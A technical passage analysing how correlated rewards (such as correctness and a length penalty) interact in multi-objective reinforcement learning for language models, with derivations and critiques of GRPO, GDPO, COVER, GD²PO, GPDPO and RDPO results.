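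Their own method keeps GRPO's weighting by standard deviation, because they consider a reward that varies more to be a stronger signal. The method divides the centred total by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations instead of by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with equal weights and standard deviations, this multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.57 at a correlation of −0.35 and 0.91 at +0.65. Groups in which the rewards conflict therefore get smaller updates. But a reward that varies widely because of its units, or because a judge is erratic, still gets more weight.

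### When a reward in the sum goes down

A model can improve on the summed reward while getting worse on one of its parts. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a condition for this, which they call the covariance law. They use the same idealized update as the formula for response length in the second section, but multiply the probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $s$ is the summed reward. For a small step size $\eta$, the new probability is approximately

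$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\left(1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\right)$$

Averaging any reward $r_m$ over the new probabilities gives its old average plus $\eta$ times its covariance with $s$. Over many prompts, the change is

$$\Delta r_m = \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\right] + O(\eta^2)$$

So a reward rises, to first order, if responses with a high total also tend to score high on that reward. For a weighted sum of rewards with weights $\lambda_j$, the covariance splits into

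$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \sigma_m^2 + \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The reward's own variance always helps it. The other rewards help if they covary positively with it and hurt if they covary negatively.

The earlier standard deviations were 0.5 for correctness and 2 for the length penalty (a negative reward, so shorter is better). If their correlation is −0.4 and their weights are equal, the covariance between correctness and the total reward is $0.5^2 + (-0.4 \times 0.5 \times 2) = 0.25 - 0.40 = -0.15$. The first term is the variance of correctness and the second is its covariance with the length reward. Because this covariance with the total is negative, accuracy falls even though correctness is part of the sum. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which changes the size of the covariance but not its sign.

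If the algorithm standardizes both rewards first, the covariance between the original correctness reward and the sum becomes $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.3$, and accuracy rises. With two raw rewards and equal weights, the first one falls only if

$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

A correlation can't be below −1, so only the reward with the smaller standard deviation can fall. In the invented group of four rollouts, the two standard deviations are similar, so a correlation of −0.58 isn't negative enough to make correctness fall, and its covariance with the total is still +0.08.

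Lu and Jiang also work through a case with only two possible responses, one long and correct, the other short and wrong. A response earns a reward of 1 for being correct and 1.5 for being short. The wrong response therefore scores 0.5 more, so each update adds $0.5\eta$ to the logarithm of its odds. If its probability starts at 20% and $\eta$ is 0.5, it reaches 75% after ten updates. When the wrong response has probability $p$, the covariance between correctness and the total reward is $-0.5\,p(1-p)$, so accuracy falls fastest when the two responses are equally likely and more slowly when one is much more likely than the other.

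The law describes only the next small step. The model's own responses determine the covariance, so its sign can change as those responses change, and so can the sign of the correlation between brevity and correctness. Training algorithms clip updates that would change a token's probability too much. Lu and Jiang prove that the law still holds with clipping as long as the clipped part of the update is small enough compared with the expected improvement.

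### Why correctness can fall after standardization

For two standardized rewards with equal weights, the law leaves no room for correctness to fall:

$$\text{Cov}(c,\; z_c + z_\ell) = \sigma_c(1+\rho) \ge 0$$

This guarantee doesn't hold for every use of GDPO. If the developer gives length twice the weight of correctness, the expression becomes $\sigma_c(1+2\rho)$, which is negative for any correlation below −0.5. The covariance can also be negative with three equally weighted rewards. For example, it is $-0.2\,\sigma_c$ if correctness has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two.

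But Liu and colleagues trained with exactly two equally weighted rewards, and correctness still fell early in their GDPO runs. The original GRPO objective departs from the law because it averages over the tokens of each response, which in effect divides the response's advantage by its length. This doesn't explain the drop, since Liu and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the batch.

A more plausible explanation is that responses share parameters, though this is an inference from how the algorithm works, since the paper doesn't isolate the cause. The law assumes that an update can change the probability of each response separately, but a real update changes parameters that affect every response to every prompt. Writing less is probably also much easier for a model to learn than answering correctly.

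In the extreme case, an update can change only the general length of the model's responses. On a prompt where correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.35 with the length reward, the covariance between the length reward and the standardized sum is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, so the update shortens responses. Because shorter responses to this prompt are less often correct, correctness changes by $0.65 \times (-0.35) \times 0.5 = -0.11$ per unit of step size, whereas the law predicts $+0.33$. A real model can also learn to solve problems better, so the actual change should lie between these two figures.

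Prompts on which every rollout is wrong make this worse. They add nothing to the average covariance in the law, but they add pressure to shorten if the rollouts' length rewards differ. If half the prompts in a batch are all-wrong and the other half are like the one above, the average pressure to shorten rises from 0.65 to 0.83. Correctness on the prompts the model can sometimes solve then changes by −0.14 instead of −0.11. Prompts on which every rollout is correct also add pressure to shorten.

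Such prompts were probably common in these runs. Liu and colleagues followed the setup of *DLER* (2025), which gave no reward to responses over its length limit. At the start of *DLER*'s training, all 16 rollouts got zero reward on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. *DLER* discarded these prompts and sampled others. Liu and colleagues also filtered prompts, but they used a quantity called "seq_reward" in their settings, which is apparently the total reward of a response. If so, the filter removed prompts with only wrong answers if every answer got the same length reward, but kept them if some answers were short and others long. Filtering on correctness alone would have removed all prompts with only wrong answers.

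Jiang and colleagues report a much larger failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with an accuracy reward and a length limit, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy and the share of responses within the limit, both in percent. The third row is the plain weighted sum of standardized rewards, without GDPO's batch step.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
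|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Standardized sum | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |

GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, but probably not because length outweighed correctness. The standardized sum treats the two rewards the same way GDPO does within each group, and it did well. GDPO's batch step only multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same number, so it can't change how correctness and length trade off in that batch.

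The size of the updates is a more likely cause than correlation. If the rewards vary in only a tenth of the groups, dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes the advantages in those groups about 3.2 times as large as they would be if every group varied. A difference in implementation could also be the cause, especially since GDPO did at least as well as GRPO on most benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

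### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity

Lu and Jiang tested how often one reward falls while others rise. They trained language models on mathematics problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules set each reward to 0 or 1. They compared nine existing ways of combining the rewards. Five work on the rewards themselves and four on the gradients the rewards produce.

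On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under eight of the nine methods while conciseness and clarity improved. Under the ninth, the model failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, this pattern appeared only under the plain weighted sum. Accuracy also fell on all the tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the method of combining rewards.

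Results on instruction following agree with the covariance law. Helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the summed reward and did not improve, while obedience to constraints had a much larger covariance and improved. But comparing a few rewards is a weak test, and helpfulness could also have stayed flat because it was harder to learn.

Lu and Jiang also measured whether the gradients of the three rewards pointed in opposing directions. Their cosine similarity was mostly zero or positive and approached zero during training. This counts against the extreme case above, in which a model can only adjust the length of its responses and the gradients of correctness and brevity point in opposite directions. But responses in these runs had at most 1,024 tokens, and the base models didn't already reason at length. The result doesn't settle what happened to Liu and colleagues' reasoning models,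 which had to shorten responses that often exceeded 4,000 tokens.

To explain the differences between models, Lu and Jiang analyse when training on a summed reward reaches its best solution. Their proof suggests that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy rewards if the model initially assigns very little probability to the best response. The proof gives sufficient conditions for success, so a model that doesn't meet them won't necessarily stall.

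Their proposed remedy, COVER, adjusts the weights during training. For each reward, it calculates the covariance within each prompt's group between the reward and the advantage after clipping, averages it over the batch, and smooths the result over time. If this falls below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone:

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

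Here $\bar c_m$ is the smoothed covariance, $c_m^*$ is the target and $\eta_\lambda$ is the step size. An earlier version of the method used targets of 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two rewards, with a step size of 0.05. If the covariance for accuracy stays at 0.05, the accuracy weight grows by 0.5% per update and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 200 updates.

With a plain weighted sum, accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) ended at 35.8%, 14.9 points below its peak. With COVER, it ended at 43.5%, 10.1 points below its peak. On the programming benchmark MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0. About two-thirds of the decline remained on both benchmarks, so raising the weight of a reward with low covariance reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On GSM8K, where all three rewards already improved together, COVER finished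 at most 0.02 below the plain sum on any of them.

A fixed target also doesn't distinguish conflict between rewards from a lack of variation in correctness. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of at most 1, so before clipping, the covariance between correctness and the advantage can't exceed the standard deviation of correctness. When 2% or 98% of the rollouts for a prompt are correct, that standard deviation is 0.14, which is below the target of 0.15. If most prompts are that hard or that easy, COVER keeps raising the weight on correctness even if no other reward opposes it. On a prompt where every rollout is wrong, the covariance is zero whatever the weight, and raising the weight on correctness doesn't reduce the effect of the length reward.

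## How large the correlations are in training

Few developers have published measurements of the correlation between rewards during training. Meituan tracked it while training its LongCat-Flash model, and Olaleye and colleagues tracked it in a small experiment on tool calling. Two other groups counted the rollouts on which the rewards disagree, which is a related but different quantity.

### Normalizing within a group keeps the correlation

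The first section noted that GDPO's normalization doesn't remove the correlation between two rewards. To prove it, suppose that within one group, rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$. GDPO replaces each reward with $A_k = (r_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. Subtracting the mean leaves every deviation as it was, and dividing by $\sigma_k$ divides every deviation by the same number, so

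$$\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2) = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2} = \rho$$

Both normalized rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is also $\rho$. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator doesn't change the correlation, because it shrinks the covariance and the product of the standard deviations by the same factor.

The invented group of four rollouts from the first section confirms this. The products of the standardized scores are −0.43, −0.43, +0.43 and −1.30, which sum to −1.73. Dividing by 3 gives −0.58, the same correlation as for the raw rewards.

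GDPO's later steps don't change the within-group correlation between rewards either. Positive weights only rescale each reward, and batch-wise normalization acts on their sum. A within-group correlation measured under GDPO is therefore the correlation between the original rewards. It changes when the model's rollouts change, or when a method transforms a reward nonlinearly or combines several rewards.

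### Three averages of the same correlation

Measuring the correlation requires combining many groups, and in some of them one reward is constant. The correlation is undefined within such a group. Including the group pulls a pooled estimate towards zero, because it adds nothing to the covariance but still adds to the other reward's variance.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a work on changing reward weights during training, derive the size of that variance. If a reward varies in $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch, its normalized scores have a variance of $M/B$ over the batch. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of groups in which each reward varies, $f_{12}$ the share in which both vary, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation in the groups where both vary. The correlation of the normalized scores, pooled over the batch, is then

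$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{f_{12}\,\bar\rho}{\sqrt{f_1 f_2}}$$

Suppose the length reward varies in every group, correctness varies in half of them, and the correlation is 0.6 wherever both vary. Averaging over only the groups with a defined correlation gives 0.60. Pooling the normalized scores from all groups gives 0.42. Setting undefined correlations to zero, as Hu and colleagues do, and averaging over all groups gives 0.30.

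These figures also change differently during training. If the model improves until correctness varies in only a fifth of the groups, the pooled figure falls from 0.42 to 0.27, even though the correlation within those groups is still 0.6. Someone watching the pooled figure might conclude that the rewards were becoming independent.

### Four tasks in one LongCat-Flash run

Bai and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash on four kinds of prompt in a single run. Each kind has its own rewards, so they looked at the correlations for each kind separately.

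| Task | Rewards | Rule that ties one reward to another |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correctness, length | Reduces the length reward if correctness is below 0.5 |
| Code | Correctness, length | Reduces the length reward if correctness is below 0.5 |
| Writing | Length, preference, rubric | Reduces length and preference if the rubric reward is below 0.5 |
| Instruction following | IFEval, rubric | None |

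Each task's curve shows the mean absolute Pearson correlation over the course of training. Mathematics, code and instruction following each have one pair of rewards, but writing has three, so its curve averages three absolute correlations.

Bai and colleagues found non-negligible correlations under GDPO's normalization, particularly in code, writing and mathematics. They plot the correlations as curves but don't give values in the text, so the finding is best treated as qualitative.

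The three tasks they single out are the ones in which a rule ties one reward to another, as one would expect if the gates produced much of the correlation. But the instruction-following pair could also look weaker because LongCat-Flash already obeyed most explicit instructions before this training began. The IFEval reward was therefore probably constant on many prompts, and some ways of averaging would count those prompts as having little or no correlation.

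The same figure shows lower correlations for RDPO, Meituan's own method, which transforms the rewards to decorrelate them before adding them. These are apparently correlations between the transformed rewards. If so, they show that the transformation worked, but not that brevity and correctness became less related in the model's responses.

It is also unclear which model produced the GDPO curves. Bai and colleagues report benchmark results for GDPO only on a smaller model from the same family, and their only comparison on the full-size LongCat-Flash is with GRPO. They may have run GDPO on the smaller model, or applied GDPO's normalization to rollouts from the large one.

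### Turning correlations into an efficiency score

Bai and colleagues summarize the problem with a score that they call effective information efficiency. It is the product of the two terms that the previous section described, one for unequal weights and one for dependence. For $n$ rewards with weights $w_k$ on the standardized scores, the full definition is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{n \sum_k w_k^2} \times \frac{n}{\sum_k \sum_l |\rho_{kl}|}$$

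GDPO weights all standardized rewards equally, so the first term of its score is 1 and only correlations between the rewards can lower the score. For two rewards, the second term is $1/(1+|\rho|)$, which is 0.77 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.53 at 0.9. The score can't fall below 0.5 with two rewards, because two identical rewards still carry as much information as one.

The floor is lower with three rewards. If their mean absolute correlation is $m$, the second term is $1/(1+2m)$, which is 0.63 when $m$ is 0.3 and 0.36 when $m$ is 0.9. A writing task therefore gets a lower score than a mathematics task with the same average correlation. Bai and colleagues average the score over the four tasks and find that it stays higher with RDPO than with GDPO throughout training. This average depends on both the number of rewards in each task and how correlated they are.

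The efficiency score describes only the correlation matrix. A score of 0.53 doesn't mean that the model learns half as fast or that half of the rollouts are wasted. Whether raising the score improves the trained model has to be tested separately.

### Sign, gates and noise

Because the measurement uses absolute values, it hides whether two rewards overlap or conflict. In the previous section's example of a writing prompt, the length reward had a correlation of −0.4 with each of the other two rewards, which had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. If both figures of −0.4 were +0.4 instead, the mean absolute correlation and the dependence term would stay the same, but the sum would behave very differently:

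| | Length conflicts with the other rewards | Length agrees with the other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute correlation | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Dependence term | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Variance of the sum | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Correlation of the length reward with the sum | 0.12 | 0.72 |

In the left column, the variance of the sum is exactly the same as for three uncorrelated rewards, because the overlap and the conflict cancel. The length reward has almost no influence there and a great deal in the right column. The published curve fits both columns, so a developer can't use it to determine which one describes the writing task.

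If a wrong answer gets no length reward, the correlation between length reward and correctness can't be negative for mathematics, or for code with a correctness reward of 0 or 1. The problem there is that correctness is counted twice.

This also limits what the measurement implies about language models in general, because the gate and the natural relation between length and correctness both contribute to the correlation. In the earlier examples, adding a gate alone raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.90 in one case and from −0.35 to +0.65 in another. Bai and colleagues can't separate the two effects without an ungated run.

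The correlation between Meituan's gated length reward and correctness probably grows during training, because more correct answers earn the full length reward as responses get shorter. At the start, perhaps half of the correct answers exceed the reference length.

Sampling noise can also inflate an average of absolute values. Even if two rewards are independent, their correlation in a small group is almost never zero, and taking the absolute value stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. For independent, normally distributed rewards, the expected absolute correlation is 0.50 in a group of 4 rollouts and 0.21 in a group of 16. If Meituan took absolute values prompt by prompt, a curve at 0.21 could mean no correlation. If it combined many prompts before taking the absolute value, the noise would be close to zero. The paper doesn't specify the order or the number of rollouts per prompt.

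The run doesn't measure how a length reward correlates with following explicit instructions, because Meituan lists no length reward for instruction-following prompts, although its gating rules mention one. The run therefore can't be used to test the earlier deductions about which kinds of instruction give a positive or negative correlation.

These correlations all come from one company's training of one family of models. A different mix of prompts, a different judge or a tighter length limit could change the size of every one.

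### Correlations in a tool-calling experiment

Olaleye and colleagues do give numbers, from a much smaller experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call outside software, using 8 prompts per step and 4 rollouts per prompt. The main reward is for accuracy. It is 0.1 for a readable call to the wrong function and up to 1 for a call with the right function, argument names and values. Rewards for format, length and structure count only if the accuracy reward is above zero.

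With only the accuracy and format rewards, the correlation between them averaged about 0.65 over training. When these two are added with weights of 1 and 0.5, their covariance makes up 34% of the variance of the sum. Covariances between rewards make up 49% of the variance when the length reward is included, and 57% with all four rewards.

The gate accounts for most of this, as Olaleye and colleagues point out. Their length reward rises with length, unlike the length rewards discussed so far, but the direction hardly matters. Responses in this experiment had at most 128 tokens, so the length reward is between 0.61 and about 0.76 for a response that passes the gate and 0 for one that doesn't. If 83% of responses pass, the average in one of the GDPO runs, and we assume that their length rewards have a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the correlation between the length and format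 rewards is 0.99. The researchers' running estimate of this correlation reached 1.000 during training. Both rewards mostly depend on whether the response passed the gate, so this figure doesn't show that long responses are nearly always well formatted.

The correlation between accuracy and format started at 0.87 and then fell. This fits the gated-reward formula in the section on gating, with format as the 0-or-1 reward and accuracy as the reward that varies among responses that pass. If accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 among those responses, the correlation is 0.76 when half of all responses pass and 0.47 when 90% do. Once nearly all responses pass, most of the variation in accuracy is among responses with the same format reward.

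These correlations are between raw rewards over a whole batch, so they also reflect differences between easy and hard prompts. With only 8 prompts in a batch, those differences could have a sizeable effect. Olaleye and colleagues say they did not record the within-group correlations that matter for GDPO.

Two rewards can be weakly correlated even when one depends on the other. In the code experiments by Hu and colleagues, a program can pass all its tests only if it runs without errors. Before training, 80.7% of the programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for the test problems ran without errors, and 14.9% passed every test. The formula for such nested rewards gives a correlation of 0.20. After training with Hu and colleagues' own method, 80.7% of programs still ran without errors and 24.1% passed every test, which gives a correlation of 0.28. Both correlations are low because most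 programs that ran still failed a test. They also pool different problems.

### Counting rollouts on which the rewards disagree

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a conflict ratio rather than a correlation. This ratio is the share of rollouts with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. It is the first of the two conflict measures that the previous section described for *GPDPO*.

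The conflict ratio looks like a correlation with the sign reversed, and for one idealized case there is an exact relation. If two rewards are jointly normal within a group, with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

with the arccosine in radians. Uncorrelated rewards give 50%, a correlation of 0.65 gives 27%, and a correlation of −0.58 gives 70%. Half of all rollouts are thus in conflict even when the rewards have nothing to do with each other. A rollout that is above average on one reward has an even chance of being below average on an unrelated one.

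The relation does not hold for rewards of 0 or 1, because the conflict ratio then also depends on how often rollouts earn each reward. Suppose two such rewards are independent, so their correlation is zero. The share of rollouts in conflict is 50% if rollouts earn each reward half of the time, 18% if they earn each 90% of the time, and 82% if they earn one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The conflict ratio also does not account for the size of the advantages, so a rollout with advantages of +1.5 and −0.01 counts as much as one with +1.5 and −1.5.

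Gating lowers the conflict ratio because short wrong answers then earn neither reward. In the earlier example, the model solves the prompt half of the time, and 60% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones are within the length limit. Without a gate, the rewards conflict on 65% of rollouts, made up of the 20% that are long and correct and the 45% that are short and wrong. With the gate, they conflict only on the 20% that are long and correct.

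### Conflicts that involve a length reward

The main experiments in *GD²PO* and *GPDPO* are on tool calling, and both use a length reward that encourages longer reasoning. The reward rises in proportion to the number of words in the model's reasoning, up to a maximum of 1 at 512 words. Correctness and length conflict in these experiments when a better-than-average call comes with little reasoning or a worse-than-average one comes with a lot.

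*GD²PO* found conflicts with every model it trained. In some models they were concentrated early in training and quickly became rare, while in others they lasted longer or peaked later. Adding a format reward to the correctness and length rewards raised the conflict ratio early in training. In another experiment, with separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, conflicts persisted throughout training. The ratio in that experiment was generally higher with 8 rollouts per prompt than with 4, so ratios from experiments with different group sizes aren't directly comparable.

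The decline in tool calling may have occurred because the length reward stopped varying, rather than because correctness and length came to agree. By the end of training, the average length reward in *GD²PO* was between 0.99 and 1.00. Once all the rollouts in a group contain 512 words of reasoning, the length reward is constant and its advantages are zero, so it can't conflict with other rewards.

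*GPDPO* reports counts of conflicting rollouts from training Qwen3-1.7B with the method from *GD²PO*. Over 200 steps of 2,048 rollouts each, 35,937 rollouts (about 8.8%) were in conflict when there were two rewards, and 58,689 (about 14.3%) when there were three.

The figure of 8.8% would imply a correlation of +0.96 if the two rewards were jointly normal and varied in every group, but it would also be about 9% if the rewards were independent and continuous and both varied in only 18% of groups. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because ties were common. *GPDPO* examined pairs of rollouts in which at least one was in conflict and one was at least as good as the other on both rewards and better on at least one. In 88% of these pairs, the rollouts tied on correctness or length.

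Whether a rollout counts as conflicting also depends on which other rollouts are in its group. *GPDPO* tested this by keeping a response fixed and changing the other responses in its group. In groups of 4, two random draws of the other responses gave the fixed response different labels in 9.2% of comparisons with two rewards and 15.9% with three. In groups of 64, these rates fell to 5.4% and 6.1%. The rates for groups of 4 are about as high as the overall conflict ratios, which suggests that many of the labels result from chance in sampling. However, the test used a single checkpoint from step 50, while the ratios cover the whole run.

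### What the two methods do with conflicting rollouts

The strict version of the method in *GD²PO* drops every conflicting rollout. The milder version drops a conflicting rollout only if the share of its signal that survives is below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. Both versions then multiply the advantages for a prompt by the share of its rollouts that they kept. In the invented group of four, the strict version keeps one rollout and multiplies its advantage by a quarter.

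With correctness and length as rewards, the strict version raised tool-calling accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the better of GRPO and GDPO, depending on the model. These gains are uncertain because the strict version's standard deviation over five runs was 1.6 to 5.0 points. With three rewards, the strict version did slightly worse than GDPO on the smallest model, and the milder version had the highest accuracy on all three models.

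In a further test, training on only the half of the rollouts with the least cancellation gave an accuracy of 61.8%, and training on only the half with the most gave 60.7%. GDPO, which uses all rollouts, reached 61.6%. *GD²PO* predicts this order, but training on the half with the most cancellation came within 0.9 points of GDPO, so those rollouts evidently still contained most of the useful training signal.

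*GPDPO* starts from the same observation. Of the rollouts that the strict filter removed in the two-reward run, 23% contained exactly the right tool calls, and 88% either Pareto-dominated another rollout in their group or were dominated by one. One rollout Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one, regardless of the group average.

The method keeps the filter but adds a second term to the training objective for pairs that include a filtered rollout. If $y_w$ dominates $y_l$, the term is

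$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u(y)$ is the average change per token in the log-probability of response $y$ since the model sampled it, and $\beta$ scales the difference. The term shrinks as the dominating response becomes more likely relative to the dominated one. Only the filtered rollouts in a pair receive this update, and the others are fixed points of comparison.

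In the invented group, rollout C dominates the other three, so the extra term makes them less likely relative to C. The term does not rank the long correct answers against the short wrong one, because each is better on one reward. The method still treats correctness and length as equally important, as GDPO does with equal weights.

Of the 52,421 recovered comparisons in the two-reward run (dominance pairs that involved a filtered rollout), 29,229 (56%) were tied on correctness and differed only in the length reward. Another 16,818 were tied on the length reward and differed in correctness, and in the remaining 6,374 one rollout was better on both.

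On API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark, *GPDPO* raised accuracy from plain filtering's 62.5% to 65.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 64.7% to 66.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The benchmark has 597 questions, so the gains are about 15 and 8 more correct answers, each from one training run and one evaluation.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested conflict filtering with a length reward that favours short answers. They trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Answers of up to 1,024 tokens received the full length reward and answers of 2,048 or more received none, whether or not they were correct. The model averaged 47.8% on four benchmarks before training, 42.6% after training with GDPO and 39.5% after training with the strict filter from *GD²PO*. Both methods cut the average answer from about 2,200 tokens to fewer than 500. In a separate evaluation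 with three runs per method, the correctness reward averaged 0.430 with the filter and 0.448 with GDPO, while the length reward was almost at its maximum with both.

Filtering may have hurt because, when brevity is rewarded without a gate, it removes long correct answers and short wrong answers, where the length and correctness rewards conflict. The update then makes short correct answers more likely and long wrong answers less likely, and both changes favour shorter responses.

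## Removing the correlation before the rewards are added

Other methods keep every rollout instead of filtering out conflicting ones, and use the measured correlation to change how they combine the rewards. Meituan's RDPO and the later WAS-PO whiten the rewards, replacing them with uncorrelated signals of equal variance, and then add these signals. CorrGRPO adds the original rewards and changes only the number it divides the sum by.

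### RDPO step by step

RDPO first replaces GDPO's z-scores, which are each reward's deviation from the group mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Bai and colleagues object that z-scores can concentrate a group's advantages on one rollout. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, its z-score is +3.75 and the other 15 get −0.25 each, so the correct rollout receives half of the group's total absolute advantage.

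Their replacement, magnitude-aware quantile normalization, sorts a group's scores on one reward and measures the gap between each score and the next:

$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the distance between the reward's 25th and 75th percentiles over the whole batch, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the logarithm compresses large gaps. The method spaces the rollouts between 0 and 1 in proportion to these gaps. It then converts each position to the value at the matching percentile of a standard normal distribution.

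The table applies this to four invented preference scores, with an interquartile range of 0.1 and $\beta = 1$. It assumes that positions run from 0.1 to 0.9, because a position of 0 or 1 would give an infinite value.

| Preference score | z-score | Position | RDPO's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.61 | 0.10 | −1.28 |
| 0.52 | −0.51 | 0.17 | −0.95 |
| 0.55 | −0.37 | 0.27 | −0.60 |
| 0.95 | +1.49 | 0.90 | +1.28 |

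The best response's share of the absolute total falls from 50% to 31%. Bai and colleagues found the same tendency in all four of their tasks. But the new values no longer average zero within the group, and the paper describes no step that recentres them. With a 0-or-1 reward, every correct answer would get +1.28 and every wrong one −1.28, however many there were of each, so some of the difference in difficulty between prompts could re-enter the signal.

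Next, RDPO estimates how the normalized rewards vary together. It computes their covariance matrix over the current batch and blends it into a running average:

$$\hat\Sigma_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma_{t-1} + \alpha\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{batch}}$$

The average smooths out noise but still follows slow changes in the correlations as the model learns. Whitening starts only after five training steps, when there is some data to base the estimate on.

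A rollout receives only the rewards that belong to its task, so RDPO uses only the matching rows and columns of the matrix. Each pair of rewards occurs in only one of Meituan's four tasks, so every covariance is specific to one task. But length occurs in three of the tasks, so a single running matrix would hold one length variance for all three.

If the vector $A$ holds a rollout's normalized rewards, the last steps are

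$$W = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2} A, \qquad S = W_1 + \dots + W_n$$

followed by GDPO's normalization over the batch. The matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the symmetric one that gives the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself. Many other matrices would also remove the correlation. Olaleye and colleagues, who use the same kind of whitening in WAS-PO, choose the symmetric matrix because it keeps each new signal as close as possible to its original reward.

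### With two rewards, whitening only rescales the sum

Suppose that two normalized rewards each have variance 1 and that their correlation is $r$. Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by their covariance matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1+r)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix only stretches this vector, by a factor of $1+r$, so $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ shrinks it by $\sqrt{1+r}$. The whitened sum is therefore

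$$W_1 + W_2 = (1, 1)\,\Sigma^{-1/2} A = \frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+r}}$$

The whitened sum is GDPO's sum multiplied by a constant, so every rollout keeps its rank and the trade-off between correctness and length doesn't change. If correctness counted nearly twice in GDPO's sum because the length reward was gated, it still does in the whitened sum.

Whitening does change the balance between tasks. The variance of GDPO's sum is $2(1+r)$, and the extra factor makes it 2 for every $r$. In the earlier example, prompts with correlations of −0.35 and +0.65 had sums with standard deviations of 1.14 and 1.82. If those are the average correlations of two tasks, whitening brings both standard deviations to 1.41, so the task with the gated reward no longer gets updates 1.6 times as large as the other's. In a run with only one task, GDPO's batch step would cancel this rescaling.

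The factor comes from an average over the whole task, so it can't correct individual prompts. If the correlation is +0.5 on one mathematics prompt and −0.5 on another, both sums get the same factor, and the first remains about 1.7 times as large as the second.

Unequal variances can change the ranking. Even after normalization within each group, a reward that is constant on many prompts has a lower variance over the batch. With variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, covariance $c$ and $D = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 - c^2}$, the coefficients of the two rewards in the whitened sum have the ratio

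$$\left(\sigma_2^2 + D - c\right) : \left(\sigma_1^2 + D - c\right)$$

The reward with the smaller variance gets the larger coefficient. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that correctness varies on half the prompts, length varies on all of them, and their correlation is 0.6 where both vary. With z-scores, the variances are 0.5 for correctness and 1 for length, and the covariance is 0.3, so the coefficients are 1.26 for correctness and 0.79 for length. In the invented group of four rollouts from the first section, these coefficients move the long correct answers from −0.37 to −0.05 and the short wrong one from −0.63 to −1.20.

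Most of this substantial shift towards correctness is not due to the correlation, because the coefficients would still be 1.41 and 1.00 if the covariance were zero.

### Three rewards on a writing prompt

With three rewards, whitening can change the ranking even if all the variances are equal. Suppose the length reward has a correlation of −0.4 with both the preference score and the rubric reward, which have a correlation of +0.6 with each other. The next table compares GDPO's sum with the whitened sum.

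| | Length | Preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in GDPO's sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient in the whitened sum | 1.42 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Correlation with GDPO's sum | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with the whitened sum | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

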